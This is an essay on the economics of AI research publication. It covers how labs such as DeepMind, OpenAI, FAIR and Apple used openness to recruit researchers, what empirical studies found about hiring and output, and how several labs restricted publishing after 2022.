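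DeepMind's paper on AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play Go, could raise the company's standing with scientists it might want to hire. A rival that copied AlphaZero took no customers from DeepMind, which wasn't selling Go programs. Still, a profile of Hassabis in The Times Magazine called it "rather odd" for a supposedly money-making company to publish the paper, since it described a key part of DeepMind's intellectual property.

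### OpenAI's founding emails

OpenAI started in 2015 with no product and little money compared with its rivals. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, proposed the project to Elon Musk that May and hoped to attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles their messages and those of their co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, as released through the court case and by OpenAI itself.

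The founders planned for exceptions to openness from the beginning. In June 2015 Altman expected a continuing discussion about which work to release. In November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted the researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule.

Most of the discussion before OpenAI's launch was about hiring. Brockman thought the announcement should appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones OpenAI wanted. Musk preferred a text for the general public, with a longer and more technical version for recruiting. By 8 December he was telling Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In their drafts, Musk and Altman both described spreading AI technology as broadly as possible and admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. They hoped the best people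 would care more about the goal and the structure. OpenAI was publicly offering openness, along with a nonprofit mission, to make up for lower pay, which economists call a compensating differential.

The package didn't hold pay down for long. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI and was cornering people at the NIPS conference. Altman believed the team was motivated by the mission, but still proposed a raise. The next day OpenAI increased its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore other offers. Openness also makes poaching easier, because the conferences where researchers present their papers are convenient places for rivals to approach them.

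Three weeks later Musk forwarded a message from someone who thought openly releasing AI was dangerous. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. But he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, and gave "recruitment purposes" as the reason. Musk answered "Yup". When Musk later sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted the part about becoming less open as evidence that he had understood the plan.

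No other document from the period is so direct. LeCun gave hiring as one of several reasons for publishing, while Sutskever gave it as the reason for sharing everything now and expected to stop later. It is unclear whether candidates foresaw this. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at *Wired* saying that giving research away seemed best in the short term but might not be later, for instance if a technology was dangerous. So OpenAI was willing to tell outsiders that its openness was conditional, though the draft didn't mention recruitment.

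Hiring mattered so much because Sutskever thought the field lacked top people. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that those ideas came from top people. He considered large computing clusters useful but less important. If he was right, a lab would gain more than it lost by giving its results away to attract better people. OpenAI says it changed its mind in early 2017, when it realised it would need billions of dollars a year for computing. Publishing helps much less with raising money than with hiring, and may make it harder, since investors usually want something that competitors can't copy.

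### Apple

Apple kept its research secret while these labs were competing to look open. Employees' contracts forbade them to discuss some of their work, even with friends and family. They could attend conferences but didn't speak there about Apple's work, and they named their employer only when asked. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Bloomberg that Apple was "off the scale in terms of secrecy". Shead, who described these rules, suggested that they were making it harder for Apple to hire.

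Brockman's email of 21 February 2016 seems to confirm this. OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since the launch, and Brockman listed what he knew about other offers to get Musk's advice on pay. He wrote that Apple was "a bit desperate" and offering people $550,000 in cash, and added: "I don't think anyone good is saying yes."

| Who | Employer | Yearly pay according to Brockman | Publication allowed |
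|---|---|---|---|
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000 salary, plus 0.25% of YC stock | Yes |
| New hires | OpenAI | $175,000 salary, plus a $125,000 bonus or the equivalent in stock | Yes |
| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000 in all, which Schulman thought could easily become $300,000 | Yes |
| Wojciech Zaremba | FAIR (verbal offer) | About $1.25 million | Yes |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook (current job) | $800,000, much of it stock | Yes |
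| Ian Goodfellow | Google (current job) | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock | Yes |
| Unnamed candidates | Apple (offers) | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock | No |

The salary differences in this table don't measure how much pay researchers would give up for the right to publish. OpenAI's founders had salaries of $275,000, half of what Apple was offering in cash, but researchers also considered large pay cuts when both employers allowed publication. Zaremba joined OpenAI for a salary 78% below the verbal offer from FAIR, which required its researchers to publish. Tulloch, whom Brockman described as very close to accepting, would have gone from $800,000 to $300,000 including the bonus. Something other than publishing made them consider these cuts. It may have been the mission, the other founders, or the hope that the stock would do well.

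Comparing what employers paid different people works no better. Facebook and Google let researchers publish and still paid some of them far more than $550,000, so a simple average would suggest that openness raises pay. Stern had the same problem with biologists and avoided it by comparing several offers made to the same person. Brockman's list can't be used this way for Apple, because he doesn't say who received Apple's offers or what other offers those people could have had.

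OpenAI's founders were earning half of Apple's offer, about the same, or much more, depending on how one values their stock. Brockman treated a $125,000 bonus as equal to 0.12% of YC stock, after discounting the stock by 20% a year for the eight years before anyone could sell it. Without the discount, that 0.12% came to about $750,000. If the founders' 0.25% was a yearly grant, it was worth about $260,000 at his discounted rate, which would bring their total to roughly $535,000, almost the same as Apple's cash.

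Brockman was also a competitor passing on hearsay. He had just persuaded several people to take less money for a cause, which may have inclined him to think that good researchers wouldn't join a company for the money. His email doesn't mention secrecy, and people may have turned Apple down for other reasons. The former Brain researcher stayed away because Apple did so little machine learning, and thought that the company perhaps didn't need many experts. We can conclude that in early 2016 a rival believed Apple was offering a lot of cash and getting poor results. This is weak support for Sauermann and Roach's finding that some scientists wouldn't give up publishing for any salary.

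Apple's own behaviour is better evidence. Within eight months of Brockman's email, it recruited at least one good researcher, hiring Russ Salakhutdinov, a prominent Carnegie Mellon professor, as director of AI research in October 2016. Like LeCun, Salakhutdinov kept a university position. In early December he announced at the NIPS conference that Apple would start publishing its research and engage more with academics. According to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016), the goal was to attract and keep talent. Engadget, in *Apple will publish its AI research*, interpreted the move the same way and expected it to help most in recruiting professors.

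The first paper followed within weeks. It described a way of training image recognition on computer-generated pictures, which are useful because their contents are already known. Reisinger (2016), in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, reported that the researchers had submitted it on 15 November, three weeks before the announcement. Apple must therefore have begun relaxing the ban within about six weeks of Salakhutdinov's arrival, and may have agreed to do so before he accepted the job.

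Apple was one of the richest companies in the world and could have kept raising its offers. Instead, despite its reputation for secrecy, it chose to publish some of its research, and it said the purpose was recruitment. Either more money wasn't attracting the people it wanted, or publishing a few papers was cheaper. Apple still kept most of its control over what it disclosed. It never explained how it would decide what to publish, and it could release a paper on synthetic images without revealing its product plans.

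### What the labs still held back

The open labs also withheld some work. By 2020 FAIR was publishing almost all its work and releasing most of its code, and in a review of FAIR's first five years Facebook promised to release code, data and tools "where possible". Reisinger noted that Apple's competitors also kept some advances secret. LeCun explains this by placing research on a spectrum from basic ideas, which are worth publishing, to product work, which involves more know-how specific to one company's systems. The company wants to keep that know-how to itself, and it would rarely make a good paper anyway. As long as the two kinds of work were easy to tell apart, a lab could publish its research and protect its products without disappointing many researchers.

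A company may also dislike a paper that embarrasses it, even if the paper contains nothing a competitor could use. In 2020 Google added a review for sensitive topics to the internal approval that employees' papers needed before publication. Reuters reported in December 2020 that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

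Earlier the same month, Google had parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Gebru had written a paper with Google colleagues and University of Washington academics about the risks of large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* covered the models' energy use, the biases they pick up from their training text and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and offered to arrange her departure if Google wouldn't tell her. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while Gebru said she had been fired.

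Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for review one day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Some Google researchers replied that reviewers had normally checked for confidential material, not judged how well a paper covered the literature. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. If those researchers were right about the earlier practice, the freedom to publish that Google had promised when recruiting them was more limited than it had seemed, since the company could start judging the content of papers whenever it had a reason to.

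Google couldn't stop this paper from appearing because some of its authors worked elsewhere, and they presented it at a conference in March 2021. A third of Brain's papers in 2017 also had outside co-authors, who could release the work over Google's objection without losing their jobs. No employer had promised researchers this protection, and papers written entirely by employees didn't have it.

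## Did companies publish in order to hire, and did their hires keep publishing?

LeCun and Apple publicly gave recruitment as a reason for publishing, and Sutskever gave it privately. If they meant it, companies should have published more when they were trying harder to hire. *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, by the MIT researcher Nur Ahmed, looked for this pattern among American companies working on AI by linking about 200 million job advertisements to about 1.1 million company publications.

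### Papers and job advertisements

It isn't enough to check whether companies that advertise more AI jobs also publish more AI papers. A company that decides to spend more on AI will probably do both, even if nobody there thinks of papers as a recruiting tool. Ahmed therefore used differences in how exposed companies were to AI. The assumption is that exposure affects how many AI specialists a company wants but has no direct effect on how much it publishes. Designs of this kind usually work in two steps:

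**AI job posts = a + b × exposure + error**

**AI papers = c + θ × predicted job posts + error**

The first equation predicts how many AI jobs a company would advertise from its exposure alone. The second uses this prediction in place of the real number, so θ reflects only the differences in hiring that come from exposure. A research director who likes both hiring and publishing would raise a company's real number of job posts but not the predicted number, and so wouldn't distort θ.

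Ahmed found that recruiting led companies to publish more AI papers, mostly in the fields where they were looking for people. To limit what competitors could learn, companies released papers of lower commercial value. *The Big Reveal*, an earlier version of the study that appeared in 2022 under the spelling Ahmad, reports that the link was stronger when companies wanted highly skilled people such as PhD holders. It also reports no increase in projects disclosed in both a patent and a paper.

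All of this fits the earlier condition for publication. A company publishes more when it has more to gain from attracting scientists, and it starts with the papers that reveal the least to competitors. Scientists with PhDs are the most likely to have other offers and to care about publishing, so they are in the best position to insist on being allowed to publish.

Some of these results may arise because people write papers after a company hires them. A company that advertises for computer vision researchers and hires them will soon publish more computer vision papers, whether or not it meant to impress applicants. Exposure to AI doesn't solve this problem, because hiring produces papers whatever led the company to hire. The patent result is more useful, because if new staff were simply adding to every kind of research, more projects should have led to both a patent and a paper. There was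 no such increase, which suggests that companies were choosing what to release, though new researchers may also take a few years to produce anything worth patenting.

The study doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal, and its design has changed. In another announcement of the 2022 talk, Ahmad (2022) counts 1.7 million publications and relies on the unexpected rise of deep learning instead of exposure to AI. The abstracts give the direction of each effect but not its size, so hiring could account for most of what companies published or for a few per cent of it.

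### Publishing for suppliers

Companies that depend heavily on AI may publish for reasons unrelated to hiring. Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025) argue in *Publishing to Coordinate* that papers help a company persuade its suppliers to adopt AI. Suppose a manufacturer wants the firms that make its parts to use AI to detect faults. Each supplier would have to hire specialists and build systems around the manufacturer's needs, and would lose much of that investment if the manufacturer stopped buying from it or lost interest in AI. A contract offers limited protection, because nobody knows what the systems will need to do in a few years. The manufacturer could reassure its suppliers privately, but only one at a time. By publishing, it gives all of them the methods for free and publicly ties its reputation to the technology.

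Jiao and colleagues tested this on large American listed companies, whose AI papers rose from 2,592 in 2014 to 6,609 in 2019. When a company's AI papers increased by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, its suppliers employed 7.1% more AI specialists the following year. The link was stronger when supplier relationships were newer and supply chains more complicated, conditions in which suppliers should be most nervous about investing. Papers didn't predict AI hiring by the company's customers, business partners or competitors, and patents didn't predict hiring by suppliers once the analysis included papers.

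The study compares each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain the result. Customers and competitors showed no effect, which also makes it unlikely that everyone was following a fashion for AI. But a company expanding its AI work might publish more papers and, in the same year, privately tell its suppliers to catch up. Its suppliers would then hire specialists even if the papers made no difference. Jiao and colleagues accept that they have no natural experiment that would rule out every such explanation.

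Suppliers are probably a bigger reason to publish for manufacturers than for FAIR or DeepMind. Manufacturing accounted for over 30% of the AI papers in the sample, and none of the lab leaders quoted earlier mentioned suppliers. But the supplier motive is still a problem for Ahmed's design, because a company more exposed to AI has more reason to want suppliers that use AI. Exposure could therefore increase publication by a route other than hiring, and Ahmed's method would wrongly attribute those papers to hiring.

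Companies may also publish to learn from the response. Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm’s creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, study this in AI by following the papers that cite a company's papers. Outside researchers extend the company's work, and the company can turn their extensions into knowledge it owns. LeCun expected much the same benefit when he said Facebook gained from anything that sped up the field.

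These explanations are compatible, since one paper can attract an applicant, teach a supplier and prompt useful work at a university. They also imply that a company should release the same papers. Jiao and colleagues think companies publish what suppliers can use and hold back what would mainly help competitors, which fits Ahmed's finding about commercial value.

### Papers as evidence of ability

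A company can use researchers' papers to decide whom to hire, and it can offer the right to publish as a benefit, but it doesn't have to do both. A closed company can hire researchers for the work they published at a university and then tell them to stop publishing.

Miserocchi and colleagues' comparison of accepted and rejected authors at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is about papers as evidence of ability. ICLR's referees score each submission from 1 to 10, and 6 means marginally acceptable. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers with an average score above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Between those scores, the decision depended a good deal on which editor handled the paper. When NeurIPS had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second editor rejected 60% of those the first had accepted. Two authors with similar papers can therefore get different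 results largely by chance.

Accepted and rejected authors still differ on average. The most common paper score was about 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected ones. To adjust for these differences, Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in scores, age, education and previous jobs. With this adjustment, acceptance raised the chance of working at one of six large technology firms by an average of 4.4 percentage points over the next three years, compared with 2.4 without it. The adjustment isn't perfect, because accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores.

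For students and postdocs, the effect reached 9.4 points by the third year. Acceptance moved men in this group into the large firms and women into tenure-track university jobs, so universities were also using acceptance as evidence when hiring.

Some of the benefit seems to have come from meeting employers at the conference. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which they can do without publishing anything, and many hold recruiting events there. Acceptance made students and postdocs about one percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year. It had no such effect for companies that sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after.

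These results show that large firms wanted people who published, but not that people chose those firms because they could keep publishing there. Apple, one of the six firms, forbade publication until December 2016. To measure how much the right to publish attracted researchers, a study would have to compare job offers with and without it, as Stern did for biologists.

### The risk of losing published researchers

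In *Reveal or Conceal* (2023), Alice Wu, who also worked on the ICLR study, used the delay before patent applications become public to measure the risk that a company's papers will help rivals recruit its researchers. Wu matched more than 40,000 computer science PhD graduates from leading American departments to their online career profiles, papers and patent applications. About 24% of the papers by authors in industry had a matching patent application from around the same time. American law normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. During that time, the employer knows that the work was worth patenting, but other companies can see only the paper.

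Wu compared people within the same company, at employers other than the six large firms. Researchers with a new paper and no matching patent were 27% more likely to change employers within a year than similar colleagues without a paper, and 51% more likely to move to one of the six. Researchers whose paper had a matching patent application were at first less likely to leave than those with a paper alone. Once the applications became public, these researchers were 13% more likely to leave and 35% more likely to join one of the six.

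The delay suggests that other companies were responding to what they could see. It is less likely that inventors stayed to make sure they got credit, because an American patent application has to name everyone who contributed, including people who have left. Wu estimates that publishing the patent applications at the same time as the papers would increase computer scientists' total innovations by about 5%, because able researchers would reach the most productive firms sooner.

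This helps innovation but hurts the researcher's current employer, so the employer has a reason to keep work secret even when it would be useless to a competitor.

The risk seems to have been greatest for smaller companies. Wu found the strongest response among researchers outside the six large firms. Miserocchi and colleagues found that publishing an AI paper made no measurable difference to whether someone at one of the six was still at one of them a year later. This suggests that the six could publicize their researchers' work with little risk of losing those researchers to smaller employers. They may still have poached from each other, because someone who left Google for Facebook would count as having stayed.

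### What researchers published after moving

FAIR and Google Brain published a great deal, but many AI researchers who went into industry worked elsewhere, often in jobs where nobody expected papers. Miserocchi and colleagues studied their output using a larger dataset of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. They compared those who moved to one of the six large firms with those who took tenure-track university posts, and followed both groups for five years before and after the move.

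| Conference papers per person per year | Average before joining a large firm | Change by year five, relative to tenure-track group | Change as a share of the earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 0.495 | −0.282 | −57% |
| AI | 0.214 | −0.099 | −46% |
| Other areas | 0.280 | −0.183 | −65% |

The 57% is a fall relative to academics, so it also depends on how the academics' output changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people joining a large firm go from 0.50 papers a year to 0.32, while people entering tenure-track posts go from 0.40 to 0.50. The output of those who joined the firm has fallen by 36%, but relative to the academics it has fallen by 0.28 papers, which is 56% of the original 0.50. In the actual data, output fell sharply among people who joined the large firms, while it dipped and then grew again among those on the tenure track.

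The numbers per person are also small. The dataset counts papers at 89 major conferences, where the average person joining a large firm had been publishing about once every two years. A relative loss of 0.282 papers a year is fewer than three papers in a decade. Across everyone who moved, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate the loss at about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year.

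Akcigit, Chikis, Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) reached a similar result with different records in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They linked publications to US Census Bureau employment data for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, which let them follow people who had stopped publishing. Such people disappear from any study that tracks researchers through their papers. They compared academics who left for industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another academic employer in the same year.

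Three years after the move, those who went to industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year and obtaining 530% more patents, relative to those who stayed in academia. The patent increase is small in absolute terms, at about 0.3 a year, because the average before the move was only 0.06. The fall in papers is about 1.4 a year, from an average of 2.09. The patent estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly twice the earlier rate to 18 times. The range for papers is a fall of between 57% and 71%.

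With more than four papers lost for every patent gained, patents can't account for most of the missing papers. Some of the research probably stayed secret, and some of the researchers probably stopped doing research and worked on products instead. The proportion who published anything in a given year fell from about 65% to about 35%. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that those who still published went from about three papers a year to about two.

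After people joined the large firms, their yearly chance of producing a highly cited AI paper rose by 0.4 percentage points relative to the tenure-track group, from a base of 0.8%, while their chance of producing one in other areas fell. Their output fell least in language processing, where the firms' computing power and data were a large advantage. It fell most, by 87%, in a group of subjects that includes computer security and how people interact with computers. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that losing this work to private labs leaves fewer independent people to check companies' systems.

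### How far the move itself explains the fall

Researchers who go into industry may differ from those who don't. The essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a 2025 study in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than those ten years in with average citations. Because the groups differ in both career length and citations, the figure doesn't show which mattered more.

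The researchers who published most seem to have gone mainly to the largest companies. People about to join one of the six companies published more than people about to enter tenure-track posts. But Akcigit and colleagues counted every kind of employer outside universities as industry, and found that people leaving academia had been writing 2.09 papers a year, compared with 3.39 for people moving within academia.

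Differences like these don't bias the results if they stay constant, because both studies compare changes in each person's output. Changes that coincide with the move are harder to account for. A researcher who hopes to join Google may rush out several papers to attract attention and then return to a normal pace, which would make the fall look too large. Miserocchi and colleagues found that output rose unusually fast before people joined the large firms. They point out that it might also have kept rising if those people had stayed in academia, which would make the true fall larger than they estimate. Akcigit and colleagues left out the year just before each move and found no sign that the two groups had been following different trends before then.

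Neither study can identify people who moved to industry because they were tired of writing papers and might have published less wherever they worked. Akcigit and colleagues also included only people who stayed in industry for at least four years. About 30% of those who left academia were no longer in industry five years later, and the comparison excludes any who returned to universities because they missed publishing.

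The averages also combine scientists at FAIR, who had to publish, with people who took engineering jobs at the same company and had no reason to. A fall of 57% could mean that everyone published about half as much, or that some researchers carried on as before while others stopped completely. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how much any company's rules held back its research staff, and a better guide to how much academics typically published after moving to industry.

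### Higher pay and fewer papers

Those who moved gained a great deal of money. Three years after leaving academia, AI researchers earned 63% more than those who had changed jobs within it, according to Akcigit and colleagues. The same comparison for scientists in all fields gives 23%. At the very top, the difference became enormous:

| Earnings at the top 1% mark, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
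| AI researchers in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| AI researchers in academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The 63% should not be read as compensation for giving up papers, because university and company jobs differ in many other ways, and companies were competing for people whose skills had become much more valuable after deep learning began to work well around 2012. Pay also rose at companies that encouraged publication.

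At Stern's discount of about 20%, a company that let a researcher worth $1.94 million a year publish would have saved $388,000 a year, about as much as a top academic's total pay. At this level of pay, even a much smaller discount would have been worthwhile while companies lost little by revealing their research.

The promise of open publication would have applied to only some of the people companies hired, because most AI researchers in industry published little. In the data of Akcigit and colleagues, industry employed 68% of AI researchers by 2019 but produced only 32% of AI papers. Academics therefore wrote about four and a half times as many papers per person as industry researchers, up from about two and a half times in 2001, when industry had 48% of the researchers and 27% of the papers. Part of this gap comes from counting former academics as AI researchers even if they no longer did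 research. Still, it widened during the years when Google Brain, FAIR and DeepMind were recruiting on the promise of open publication. Companies were already publishing far less per researcher than universities before the restrictions that came after 2022.

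## Which AI labs restricted publication after 2022, and which did not?

Between early 2023 and spring 2025, OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind restricted what their researchers could publish. Meta reportedly added publication checks at FAIR later in 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, kept publishing how it built its models. OpenAI explained its decision publicly, but most of what we know about the rules at Google, Google DeepMind and FAIR comes from employees who talked to journalists.

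None of these labs stopped publishing altogether, so it matters what each one held back. A lab can release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run and adapt it. It can release its training methods, meaning the model's design, the data and the learning procedure, which a competitor needs to build something similar. It can also release results that its models produce, such as a proof of a theorem, and safety findings, such as evidence that a model deceives its users.

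A lab can publish a model's weights but withhold its methods, or the reverse. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama language models and called them open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of that term, disagreed, partly because Meta gave no information about the training data, as heise pointed out in *FAIR*. Google did the opposite with the transformer in 2017, when it published a design that others could build and train themselves.

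Publishing training methods probably matters most for recruitment. A paper about a new method names the people who thought of it and lets other researchers build on the idea, which downloadable weights don't do unless a paper comes with them.

### OpenAI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research, but that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. It didn't list competition as a reason to publish less. It also didn't mention recruitment, which Sutskever had privately given two years earlier as the reason to share everything for the time being. The charter didn't specify who would decide whether a piece of work was too dangerous to publish.

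OpenAI acted on these concerns in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It feared misuse and at first released only a version about 8% as large, according to *ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of OpenAI's later chatbot. Larger versions followed in stages, and the full model came out that November. OpenAI withheld the training data and code but published a paper on the model's design. It did the same for GPT-3 in 2020, and gave that model's size and the mixture of texts it was trained on.

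OpenAI restricted what it published about GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the model was a transformer, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then used human feedback to shape its behaviour. It gives no further details of the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

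OpenAI was careful about what it did include. One section explains how its researchers forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They fitted the equation

**L(C) = aC^b + c**

L is the loss, C is the computing power used in a run, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small runs (c is the loss that would remain however large the run). The forecast was highly accurate, but OpenAI left out the values of the constants, and its graph shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers outside OpenAI could see that the forecast had worked, but they could not calculate how much computing power GPT-4 took and would have to repeat the work to use the result.

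OpenAI disclosed much more about safety. It attached a long account of GPT-4's risks, including disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and released its software for testing models. It also planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the two reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, competition and safety, were self-evident. In a passage quoted by downes.ca, he said that building GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time and that many companies wanted to do the same. He considered safety a weaker reason than competition for the moment. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that he also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research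 so openly, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. A speaker in STVP's *Open source vs closed source AI* (2024), a Stanford recording, similarly said that competition explained the secrecy for now and that safety would explain it once models became more capable.

OpenAI became less open earlier than Sutskever had implied in a 2016 email to Musk. He had expected it to share less as it got closer to building AI, when the danger was supposed to justify secrecy. Competitors emerged before that danger did, and by 2023 OpenAI had stopped publishing the methods behind its main model. Sutskever, its chief scientist, still considered safety a weaker reason for secrecy than competition.

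In April 2026, OpenAI issued a new statement of its principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which neither promised to publish research nor ruled it out. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) treats the statement as a new version of the charter. If it is, OpenAI dropped the old line about publishing most research without replacing it. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but didn't mention this change. He called the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced" in retrospect.

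### Google's rule of February 2023

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jeff Dean told Google's AI staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, as The Washington Post first reported. Dean had previously run the department like a university, and it had produced nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to the Post's account as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Under the new rule, according to Fox Business's summary of the Post story, researchers could release a paper only after Google had taken the opportunity to put its findings into products.

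The Post relied on people familiar with the meeting where Dean announced the change. Their account doesn't include a maximum delay or who judged whether Google had made enough use of a finding. A paper on a mathematical question with no commercial use could presumably come out at once, while a paper on a better way to train language models might wait months or even years, depending on the product schedule. Google was also speeding up its product launches at the time, which would have shortened the wait.

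OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google had introduced in a published paper. Fox Business reported that Google's new rule came partly from concern that its papers had helped OpenAI develop the chatbot. Two months before Dean's announcement, the former Brain researcher had judged that Google was giving up its peacetime reasons for publishing.

By holding papers back until a product is ready, Google gets a head start and can still offer the scientists it recruits the chance to publish eventually. But researchers who have to wait for a product launch can't respond quickly if a rival publishes the same idea first. When FAIR posted its paper on memory networks, DeepMind responded within days.

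### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that the combined lab had tightened the internal review that employees' papers must pass before publication. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, as The Next Web noted in *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI.

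The best-known part of the policy is an embargo, a required delay before researchers can release a finished paper. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it lasted six months and applied to some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the delay sometimes lasted up to six months, so six months may have been a maximum in practice. Researchers also had to get approval at several stages, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. ITdaily attributes the embargoes to DeepMind's management, but none of these accounts names the people who decided what counted as strategic.

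Some papers couldn't come out at all. ITdaily lists three kinds that DeepMind blocked:

- papers with sensitive information about the Gemini models
- papers in which Gemini compared badly with competitors
- in some cases, papers that revealed vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems, because publishing them might look hostile

A six-month embargo can delay a paper's presentation by more than six months. Suppose a team finished a paper on 1 May 2026, before the 6 May NeurIPS deadline, but the embargo also barred them from submitting it. They could post a preprint on 1 November, after the conference had chosen its papers. If they waited for the following year's meeting, the work would be a year and a half old when they presented it. They could try another conference sooner, but a rival might publish the same idea in the meantime.

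The embargo also protects the company only partly. In the earlier example, leakage cost a lab with a product $80 million a year, while publishing gained it $15 million. If a six-month delay halved the loss, the lab would still lose $40 million. Such a lab should block its most useful papers outright and embargo those that would do less damage, which is roughly how DeepMind's policy seems to work.

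DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. But a current researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use ..." a remark Márquez repeats in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Both statements can be true, because a lab can publish a lot while holding back its most valuable ideas.

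Hassabis later confirmed the general trend. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure, DeepMind and other companies couldn't share some things as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable. His statement is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts because he ran the lab and had once presented open publishing as part of its academic character.

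No newer DeepMind rule on papers appears to have become public, and Nolan was still describing the 2025 policy in August 2026. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reported that employees had protested against contract clauses that restricted criticism of the company for life. Google replied that it didn't apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too.

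### The extra review at FAIR

Six people told The Information that FAIR's projects now need stricter internal review before release, according to The Decoder's summary of the October 2025 report. Meta was then reorganising its AI research around a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. heise describes the change as additional rounds of internal reading before researchers can publish anything. If that is accurate, the review covers every FAIR paper, while Google DeepMind applied its embargo only to some papers on generative AI. The accounts don't say who reviews the papers, how long the review takes or what would make a paper fail.

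According to heise, the reasons were that other companies could benefit from FAIR's publications and that Meta wanted its scientists to spend more time on products. A Meta spokesperson denied that it had prevented researchers from publishing. The six people may still be right about the review, since Meta could add an approval step without rejecting any papers. Researchers would then face delays and be less certain about what they could publish, but they would be unable to publish papers only if the reviewers later became stricter.

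In September 2025, LeCun, who had once called publication a requirement at FAIR, considered stepping down. This was partly because Meta had appointed someone else as chief scientist of the new group, so the publication rules alone don't explain his reaction.

### How well the reasons fit the rules

A restriction motivated mainly by competition should appear when a rival becomes a threat and cover whatever the rival could use, while one motivated mainly by safety should appear when models become capable of more harm and cover whatever would help someone cause it.

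The safety explanation fits GPT-2 well. OpenAI published how the model worked, which is what a competitor needed to know, but withheld the weights that someone would have needed to produce spam or fake news. OpenAI also had no product to protect in February 2019. Altman later came to think the worry was misplaced, but that doesn't mean it was insincere.

Google's 2023 rule fits the commercial explanation just as well. Google introduced it three months after a rival's product succeeded, and allowed papers to be published once it had used the work in a product, which wouldn't make a dangerous method any safer. DeepMind's embargo is also hard to explain as a safety measure, because the reported policy singled out papers for their strategic value. A six-month embargo could give defenders time to prepare, but if that were its purpose, its length should depend on how long the defences take.

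Some of DeepMind's restrictions don't fit either explanation. A paper showing that Gemini performs worse than a competitor's model contains little that the competitor could copy and nothing that would help a criminal. It would mainly embarrass Google, which had already objected to unflattering papers in 2020. Such restrictions may annoy researchers more than other restrictions do, because they can prevent researchers from reporting their findings as well as delay them.

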